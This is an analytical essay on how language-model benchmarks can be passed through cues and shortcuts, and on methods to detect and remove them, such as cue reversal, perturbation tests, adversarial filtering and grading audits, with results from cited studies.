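The inference benchmark SNLI is a good test case because a classifier can label about 70% of its hypotheses correctly without the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, 2022) tested whether a model given the premise ignores it. They trained the language model RoBERTa on premises and hypotheses together, and it scored 91%. They then took items that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had labeled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed.

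In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis is false. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that uses only the hypothesis would give the same label both times and get the rewritten item wrong.

RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, compared with 33% for guessing and 16% for the word-counting model. RoBERTa was therefore mostly using the premise, even on items where a cue would have been enough. But the paper's title overstates this a little. When the new premise made a possibly true hypothesis definitely true, accuracy was only 42%. Crowd workers tended to add details to hypotheses that might be true, and RoBERTa may have kept treating such details as a sign of uncertainty even after the new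 premise confirmed them.

A partial-input baseline that fails doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Only the combination reveals the label:

| Code word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
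|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | Might be true | False |
| C | False | True | Might be true |
| E | Might be true | False | True |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so a model that sees only one of the two sentences can't use its code word to predict the label, but a model that sees both can get every item right by memorizing nine combinations of code words.

The real SNLI contains milder cases. When Feng and colleagues trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which closes 15% of the gap to a perfect score. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and only the word "camera" from the premise, the model correctly answered that the hypothesis was false, presumably because children in the captions tend to smile at cameras. A camera does not contradict crying, so the model was relying on a cue that a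 hypothesis-only baseline cannot find.

### Models that work out the missing question

Models can also answer correctly without seeing the question by using something better than a surface cue. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 55.7% of the school science questions in ARC, where guessing would get about 25%. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs, and longer reasoning added little.

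They then sorted 180 written reasoning traces on ARC by strategy. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts about the options, discarded options that were false in themselves, or guessed the missing question and answered it. The guessed question meant the same as the original in 83% of the cases where this last strategy gave the right answer, and in 9% of the cases where it gave a wrong one. In a similar experiment in 2024, LLaMA-2's guessed question meant the same as the original in 42% of the cases where it answered correctly. Superficial cues were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer.

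A model's written reasoning trace may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues tested the traces. The models mostly gave the same answers with and without reasoning, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right.

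Whether inferring the missing part of a question is a skill or a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If a model infers from four answer options that an ARC question is about renewable energy, and then picks the renewable source, it has used the knowledge of science that ARC tests. On a false-belief test, the same behavior would be a shortcut. Given only the question about Sally and the options "in the basket; in the box", a model trained on enough text can guess that the missing story is the usual one, in which Sally doesn't see the object moved. It would then answer "basket", which would be wrong if Sally had watched the move. The test is meant to measure whether a model can tell these two stories apart.

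In normal use, the model can see the question and doesn't need to guess it. Most models did far better on ARC and MMLU with the question than without, so they weren't relying on the options alone. They may have done so more on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well without the question as with it when they didn't reason before answering. Seeing the question made more difference when models reasoned first.

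### Comparing items the baseline gets right and wrong

The easiest way to test whether a system relies on the shortcut is to compare its accuracy on the items that the baseline gets right with its accuracy on the others. This requires no new items. Pacchiardi and colleagues made this comparison and called their result inconclusive, partly because the items with helpful cues may also be easier.

Difficulty alone can produce a large gap between a model's accuracy on the items a shortcut baseline gets right and its accuracy on the items the baseline gets wrong. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and a model that uses no cues solves 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The baseline gets 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, perhaps because question writers use stock phrases in easy questions. Easy items then make up two thirds of those the baseline gets right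 and a quarter of those it gets wrong. The model's accuracy is therefore about 77% on the first group and 60% on the second, a gap of 17 points.

Comparing which items a system and a simple baseline get right is better at showing that the system doesn't rely on the baseline's shortcut than at showing that it does. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied benchmarks on which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to name the step where it went wrong. On one of them, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees the words of only one step at a time each got 82 of 163 runs right, but only 36 of those runs were the same. GPT-4.1 found the error in 57% of the runs that the classifier got wrong and 44% of those it got right, so the classifier's cue cannot account for GPT-4.1's score.

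If a cue works on nearly every item, there are too few items where it fails to test whether a system relies on it. On another of the benchmarks, for example, a rule that looks only at where the agent's written reasoning stops fails on one run out of 311.

### Moving the cue

A more direct test changes the cue and leaves the correct answer alone. For two-choice items, the formula for aggregate accuracy gives the size of the effect. If a cue is right a fraction h of the time, reversing it makes it right 1 − h of the time, and accuracy falls by

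(1 − c)·s·(2h − 1)

Half of this drop is what the cue added to the original score, compared with guessing. System A's score drops from 74% to 26%, so the cue added 24 points. This calculation assumes that the rewritten items are no harder than the originals.

Xu and Gao ran such a test on the 311 runs, which come from the Who&When Pro benchmark. Its developers had made an agent go wrong at a chosen step of a text game. As a side effect, the agent wrote down no reasoning after that step, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. To move this cue, Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for all the later steps. The error stayed at the same step, but the last step with reasoning was now step 30.

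| Model | Accuracy on the original runs | Points lost when the cue moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark (two versions) | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the benchmark (two versions) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The cue was available to all of these models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not follow it, and would have scored far higher if they had. The small models trained on the benchmark's answers depended on it heavily, and would have been about 41 points ahead of GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard.

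The added text might itself have made the task harder, so Xu and Gao measured that too. With the added text, Qwen3-8B scored 4.5 points lower before training, and a classifier that gets no information about where the reasoning stops scored 9.0 points lower. The added difficulty therefore accounts for at most about nine of the points that the trained models lost.

At most 26 of those models' 310 answers moved to step 30, and the other new mistakes landed at various steps after the error. If Xu and Gao had counted only the answers that followed the cue to its new place, they would have missed most of the models' dependence on it.

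### Shortcut Suite

Earlier language models did much worse on tests of this kind. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined items from HANS with new versions of ordinary inference items to make Shortcut Suite. The table shows the results for one HANS heuristic, which is to answer "entailment" when all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The models saw a few solved examples first.

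| Model | Ordinary items | Heuristic is right | Heuristic is wrong | Heuristic is wrong, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 57.8% | 100% | 3.6% | 66.2% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 35.6% | 100% | 0% | 9.7% |

LLaMA2-70B looks like a clear case of a model using the heuristic, and reasoning step by step largely fixed this. ChatGLM3-6B's scores follow a similar pattern, but it probably answers "entailment" every time, regardless of shared words. A model that did this would score 100% on items where the heuristic is right, 0% where it is wrong, and 33% on the ordinary items, which have three equally common labels. ChatGLM3-6B's scores are almost exactly these. Only the score on ordinary items distinguishes this behavior from using the heuristic.

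In another test from the suite, Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant truth with a negative word to each hypothesis, such as "and green is not red". GPT-4's accuracy without solved examples fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. They interpret this as reliance on negation, but a good part of the 31-point drop may come from the oddness of the added text. Padding without a negative word, such as "and red is red" repeated five times, also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, to 67.4%.

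### Changing details that should not matter

Perturbation tests change details that should make no difference and check whether the system's answers change. They don't require anyone to name a cue first. In the best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, into templates. Each template produced 50 new problems with different names and numbers.

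A second set of problems adds a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
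|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". The two sets of problems should be judged separately because the evidence from the second is much stronger.

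The drops in the middle column are small, and some of them may be noise. The 50 versions of a problem are not independent, since a model that does badly on one version will probably do badly on the others. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows for this and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new problems when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty seems to have been with calculating rather than with working out what to calculate. Two others, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, did seem to be repeating patterns from training.

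The irrelevant clauses lower scores by far too much to be noise, but the cause is in some doubt. One problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Schoolchildren learn that the numbers in a word problem are meant to be used, so a careful reader might well suspect that the donation is supposed to matter.

Any extra clause might also be distracting, regardless of its content. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests this with filler clauses that contain the same number as the misleading clause but give no reason to calculate with it. With step-by-step reasoning, this filler lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, about half as much as the misleading clauses did. Filler without a number had no detectable effect. In that experiment, therefore, about half of the drop caused by misleading clauses came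 from the presence of an extra number, and the other half came from the calculation the clause seemed to call for.

Later models cope much better with irrelevant text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added plausible but irrelevant sentences to the same 100 original problems. It scored models on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.97, compared with an accuracy of 0.98 on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95, compared with 0.94, and the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. These figures are only roughly comparable with those from GSM-Symbolic, because a program wrote the added sentences and they may be less misleading than GSM-Symbolic's handwritten clauses.

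The same models did very badly on problems with an impossible premise. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed out the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have made them less likely to point out the problem. That can't be the whole explanation, since all the models did point out the problem in more than 90% of cases when a necessary figure was missing. They apparently detected when a calculation was impossible, but seldom when its result made no sense.

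Other changes to the input still lower some 2026 models' scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points on average with its thinking mode on. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) found that misleading material in long scientific exchanges lowered Claude Opus 5's score by a few points in some conditions and by far more in others. Neither result is evidence of a shortcut, because typos and misleading material make a task harder for people too.

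### When a low score is the misleading one

A system can also score badly on a capability it has. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review six widely used physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), because the low scores didn't match physicists' experience of working with the models. The physicists attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grading program, and 19 to the model.

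In one case, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. In another, the question asked for an energy without defining the units of a quantity called spin, and two common conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. The physicists corrected such items or removed them, and the scores rose. These are the figures for GPT-5.6-Sol:

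| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100, 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100, 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100, 82 |

Some of these increases are too large. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They never checked whether it had received credit for wrong answers, or whether questions it had passed were also flawed. On HLE-Physics, they removed 86 of the 98 failed questions. If a model answers 47.3% of 202 questions correctly, removing 86 of the questions it failed raises its score to about 82% with no new correct answers. Removing questions can therefore account for the whole increase.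 It is fair to remove flawed questions, but the physicists should also have reviewed the ones the model passed.

CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions, kept 49 and used the same grading method before and after. The CritPt evidence is also fairly strong. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the challenges with their original wording, when graded against answers the physicists had derived themselves. Even if the model had failed all 14 challenges they didn't review, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis had reported. The model may have had different tools in the two runs, so the grading may not explain the entire difference.

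This also happens outside physics. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes an agent that correctly refused a request but lost credit because it didn't use the words the grading program searched for. Another agent's correct diagnosis failed grading because it lacked the expected headings.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what somebody knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s with the example of language. People who know their grammar perfectly well still lose track of long sentences when tired or distracted. Similarly, a child may understand false beliefs but still fail the Sally task because the story was too long to remember.

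Language models can fail for comparable reasons. Długosz and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did much worse on math problems, and often gave no answer at all, when the examples in the prompt used a new format. They compare this to dual-task interference, people's difficulty in doing two things at once, but stress that the comparison is a metaphor. After the physics review, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed some questions, including one that asked for the sum of three symmetry factors. On all four attempts it found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128, instead. It evidently could do the physics, but its answers should still be marked wrong.

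The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because an admirer of a system can blame any failure on performance. Anyone who claims that a system has hidden competence should therefore name the demand that interfered and predict how the system will do without it. If a clumsy answer format is to blame, a simpler format should raise the score without giving away the answer. Asking the model to list who was in the room when the ball moved, for example, would make the Sally task easier partly by doing some of the reasoning for it.

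A system can have a capability and still follow a cue that suggests a different answer. Reversing the cue shows which one the system follows when they conflict, but removing the cue is a better test of whether the system can answer without it.

### Which results justify which conclusion

The two tests together separate cases that a single score cannot. The table assumes a system that scored well on the original items.

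| Cue removed | Cue reversed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Well below chance | The system depends on the cue and shows no sign of the capability |
| Well above chance | Much lower | It has at least part of the capability, but the cue can override it |
| As high as before | As high as before | It has the capability, for items of this kind |
| Near chance | Near chance | It was using some other cue, or the changes made the items too hard |

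Before concluding that a system lacks a capability, researchers also have to rule out a bad test. The altered items need correct answers that people agree on, the grading has to accept every valid form of those answers, and the system should fail in more than one format. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the system as tested. Qwen3-8B, for example, did not depend on where the reasoning stopped until it was trained on the benchmark.

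When a system has only part of a capability, it is best to report which part. RoBERTa used the premise on most of the rewritten SNLI items, but not reliably when the hypothesis contained extra details. A score of 73% on the altered items would not show this difference, and neither did the original 91%.

A system that passes one test of reliance may still be using a different cue. The trained versions of Qwen3-8B still scored roughly 64% to 69% after the cue had moved, higher than GPT-4.1 on the same runs. They may have learned to find errors, or they may be recognizing how the faulty steps are worded. Xu and Gao found that a simple word classifier, reading each step on its own, picks out the faulty step in all 311 original runs because the reasoning in those steps has a recognizable wording. When they reworded the faulty steps, the classifier still found 273 of 285. Until somebody removes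 this second cue as well, the 64% to 69% accuracy can't count as evidence that Qwen3-8B checks one step against another.

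## Removing the items that can be guessed

If a simple method can guess the answers to many of a benchmark's items, the easiest repair is to delete those items. Nobody has to write new ones, and the answers to the remaining items have already been checked. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they dropped 405 questions from the test of dangerous biology. In the systematic version, called adversarial filtering, researchers train simple classifiers on part of the benchmark, delete the items the classifiers predict best, and repeat the process on what is left.

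### AFLite and WinoGrande

The best-known filter is AFLite, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced in *WinoGrande*. They wanted a larger and harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. The questions come in pairs like this, called twins. Language models already scored about 90% on a variant of the challenge, and Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that patterns in the wording were helping the models.

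Crowd workers wrote 77,000 new questions, and 53,000 of these passed a check by other workers. AFLite then worked as follows:

1. Train the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard those. Use it to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding, each on a different random 10,000 questions. Have each one predict the answers to the questions it did not train on.
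3. Score each question by the share of these predictions that are right.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 75%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a round deletes fewer than 500 questions, or fewer than 10,000 are left.

Filtering left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the original set. In one of the deleted questions, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A classifier can answer correctly by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loves. In the paired question, which uses "dull" instead, it can match that word to the blocks he ignores. A search for single words that predict the answer would miss this cue, because it depends on how two words match.

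At launch, the best model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande and people scored 94%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

The filter also split up many twins, because it could delete one and keep the other. About a third of the surviving questions have no twin according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, and slightly more than half according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). A system may be able to guess the answer to a question without its twin from a cue in the wording the two shared, which could not have given the right answer to both.

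### Cues and easy items

AFLite's classifiers use the whole question. They may predict an item well because it contains a cue or because RoBERTa can already do what the item tests, and the score does not show which.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, the inference benchmark based on photo captions:

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
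|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa without the premise | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Filtering also shrank the training set, but training on a random subset of the same size lowered RoBERTa's accuracy only to 88.3%. The second row is good evidence that the filter removed many of the cues in the hypotheses, though not all, since guessing would get 33%. The third row suggests that it also removed easier or clearer items, because people presumably don't rely on SNLI's cues, yet they score ten points lower on the items that remain. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may delete items that are genuinely easy.

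"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" defends AFLite mainly on the grounds that models trained on filtered data do better on other tests. On the HANS items where word-matching heuristics fail, RoBERTa averaged about 60% after training on filtered SNLI and 46% after training on the full dataset, which is three times as large as the filtered one. On most of the other tests, the two versions had similar scores. This is a good argument for filtering training data, but it does not show that a filtered benchmark is a better test.

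### Audit-Prune

A filter can avoid deleting items that are merely easy if its classifier cannot use the capability being tested. Namjoo and colleagues used this approach in Audit-Prune to clean the two-option version of TruthfulQA. The Audit-Prune classifier uses only the six style features from their audit, such as the number of negative words and the length of the answer.

Audit-Prune gives every pair of answers a score for how strongly it reinforces the style cues:

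b = Σ |β_f| · |d_f|, summed over the features f on which the pair leans the same way as the benchmark

Here d_f is the difference between the correct and the incorrect answer on feature f, in standard deviations, and β_f is the classifier's weight for that feature. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.2 for length, and correct answers in the benchmark tend to have more negation and to be longer. If a pair's correct answer has two standard deviations more negation than the incorrect one but is one standard deviation shorter, negation contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score and length contributes nothing.

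The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the classifier's AUC by cross-validation, keeping the two answers to each question together.
2. If the AUC is above 0.53, delete the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the classifier on the remaining pairs, recalculate all the scores, and return to step 1.
4. Once the AUC is at or below 0.53, go through the deleted pairs and restore any whose return keeps it there. Repeat until no more can return.

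Refitting matters because each deletion changes which cues are strongest. When Namjoo and colleagues calculated the scores only once and deleted pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. With refitting, Audit-Prune deleted 403 of the 790 pairs and then restored 89, leaving 476. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and the classifier's accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. The procedure runs until the AUC on these same pairs is at most 0.53, so the final 0.528 is not independent evidence that the set is clean.

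Namjoo and colleagues ran 14 open-weight models on TruthfulQA-476 and the full benchmark to see whether the smaller version still ranks models in the same order. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.915. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them scored below 0.915, so the cleaning reordered the models only a little more than random deletion would. Some reordering is desirable, because a model that had relied on the cues should drop in the ranking. The largest model tested was Qwen2.5-14B, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

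The deletions were uneven across topics. All 11 questions on one kind of confusion about location survived, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions, 6 of 21 on myths and fairy tales, and 1 of 10 on politics. "Nothing happens" is often the right answer to a question about a superstition, so Audit-Prune probably deleted many sound questions of the kind TruthfulQA was designed to include.

### The cue-flipped test

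Namjoo and colleagues also used their 131 cue-flipped pairs, in which the false answer has the style of a true one, to compare classifiers trained on the full TruthfulQA with classifiers trained on the cleaned version. Each classifier judged whether an answer was true from a language model's embedding of it. These are the results for five of the nine language models they tried:

| Embeddings from | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the cleaned 476 |
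|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

The improvements for these five were statistically significant. The differences for the other four were not, and one of them did slightly worse after cleaning. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine. Classifiers trained on cleaned data therefore learn less about style, but two of the five still did worse than guessing on the flipped pairs. The six-feature classifier, trained on the cleaned pairs, still chose the false answer every time. The flipped pairs are so extreme that even a slight remaining preference for negation determines the answer.

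A low AUC on six features does not rule out a cue in a seventh. "It is a myth" and "It is a fact" have identical values on all six, since neither contains negation or hedging and their words match in number, length and variety. If "myth" appeared mostly in correct answers, a program could use it to guess, but Audit-Prune would not detect the cue or delete any pairs because of it. Namjoo and colleagues say that a low AUC does not certify the set as free of leaks. They compared their method with AFLite, which left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size, but that comparison uses the measure that Audit-Prune minimizes. AFLite may have removed other cues that the six features do not capture.

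### Training a text-only model on the test set

A trained language model can find cues that nobody has listed. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend that developers of image and video benchmarks use one before release. Using only the text, they train Qwen2-7B on four fifths of the test questions and their answers, then score it on the remaining fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.

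Comparing this score with the same model's score before training separates the ability the model already had from what it learned about the benchmark. The scores below are the average probability the model gives the correct option, with partial credit for close numerical answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
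| CV-Bench (questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in the two benchmarks with large gains are generated from templates, which leave patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

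A model that has not trained on the benchmark would miss much of what can be guessed. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 before training, about the same as on MMStar, but training raised its score by 13.6 points. A small gain from training doesn't mean that a benchmark requires the images, though. Training on MMMU barely raised the model's score, yet GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from general knowledge.

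Brown and colleagues also turned the scores into a filter, which deletes the questions with the highest scores, retrains and repeats, much like AFLite. The cleaned benchmark that they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, comes from hand-written rules instead. The rules delete 54% of the questions, such as those about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. To test the result, they used a video model that had trained on 10,000 similar questions:

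| | With the video | Without the video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Deleting the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 points, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. With the automatic filter, run separately on each type of question, the difference was only 14.1 to 14.7 points. Shortcuts remain in the cleaned version, where the extra training still raises the model's score without the video by 11.7 points, compared with 18.8 on the original. The rules also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

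On MMMU, where the trained model had learned almost no patterns, Brown and colleagues deleted the 100 questions with the largest gains. This had the same effect as deleting questions at random, as expected if there are few learnable patterns to remove.

### An examination for judges

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether a benchmark filtered with one model is also free of questions that other models can guess. The test used 11,990 four-option questions that a Ukrainian state commission published, with official answers, for appellate judge candidates.

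Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, eight times per item and in a random order each time. Shuffling keeps a model that favors option A from passing an item because the answer happens to be there. Ovcharov deleted every item that Haiku got right five or more times, which would happen by chance on 2.7% of items. He also deleted nine items with too few usable replies, which left 8,128. Haiku's correct guesses were concentrated in certain items. It was right all eight times on 1,419 of the original questions, while chance alone would produce fewer than one.

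He then ran other models on the items he had kept, with the question still hidden and the options in their published order. In a single fixed order, a preference for one position can look like skill. The accuracy to expect from a model's habit alone is

habit = q_A·a_A + q_B·a_B + q_C·a_C + q_D·a_D

where q_A is the share of items on which the model picks A, and a_A is the share on which A is correct. Llama 3.1 8B picks A on 92% of the items, and A is correct on 29% of them, so its habit alone earns 28.7%.

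| Model | Accuracy without the question | Expected from habit | Excess in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the filtering model | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

GPT-5.6 can answer half of the filtered set correctly without seeing the questions, although Haiku's score suggests that filtering removed the guessable items. The other 13 models that Ovcharov tested all scored within about three points of what their answering habits alone would produce.

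As a check, he moved the correct answer into each of the four positions in turn on 400 items. A model that ignores the content of the options picks each position at a fixed rate. The four rates add up to 100%, so its accuracy averages 25% across the four versions, even if it strongly favors one position. GPT-5.6 averaged 50% and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 36%.

The questions had been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorized them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked two of the strong models to reproduce it, which nobody could do from knowledge of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But when the question was withheld, neither model did better on the items it seemed to remember. He did not report this check for GPT-5.6.

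Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation. One question is about what children under 14 may do on their own. The correct option is to make "minor" everyday transactions, and a wrong option has "various" everyday transactions. Somebody who knows Ukraine's civil code can recognize the correct phrase without seeing the question. Simple cues help little on this test, since picking the option with the most words is right only 30.1% of the time. So when GPT-5.6 answers without the question, it is partly using knowledge the examination is meant to test, although a judge also has to apply the law to the question asked.

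If so, that would explain why the filter failed against stronger models. A model with more legal knowledge than Haiku can rule out more of the wrong options, and filtering with that model would delete the items that test this knowledge. The filter still helped somewhat. GPT-5.6 got 78.9% on a sample of the deleted items, which implies about 60% on the whole examination before filtering and 51.5% afterward.

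### Replacing the wrong options

Ovcharov also tried to repair items instead of deleting them. He replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions from the same area of law, matched for length and type, so that every option was a true statement of law. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

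A score below chance also leaks information about the answer, because a program can beat chance by avoiding whatever the model picks. Ovcharov says the new version is as exploitable as the old one, which seems too strong for a test with four options. Rejecting Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would be right 27.7% of the time, much less than 38.6%. A classifier trained on the new options might do better, because one way of choosing the replacements made the three wrong options resemble each other, so the correct one stood out.

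LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss university law exams, showed no such leak. In all 1,655 of its four-option items, the options only point back to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii", so they contain no law for a model to recognize. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8% without the question, and 80.8% and 64.2% with it. Ovcharov concludes that the problem cannot arise with options of this kind, but he only prompted existing models. A classifier trained on LEXam's answers might still learn, for example, that "none of the statements" is seldom right.

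### A benchmark made of one model's mistakes

A more general problem is that removing the items a model answers correctly can make that model look worse than equally capable ones. Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42 in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), imagines a developer who tests a frontier model and keeps only the 30% of items it gets wrong. That model scores 0% on the resulting benchmark. A second model that is equally good but makes its mistakes independently would be expected to score 70%.

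Suppose the first model fails 30 of 100 items, and the developer removes the 70 it solved. The second model solves 21 of the remaining 30 but would have failed 21 of the 70 that were removed. Both models solve 70 of the original 100 items, yet on the filtered benchmark the first scores 0 out of 30 and the second scores 21. The second model's advantage would be smaller in practice because real models tend to fail on the same items. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that this gives developers an incentive to top the leaderboard with models that make different errors instead of fewer. They add that the filter can delete every item for a skill that the filtering model has already mastered, so a later model could lose that skill without anyone noticing.

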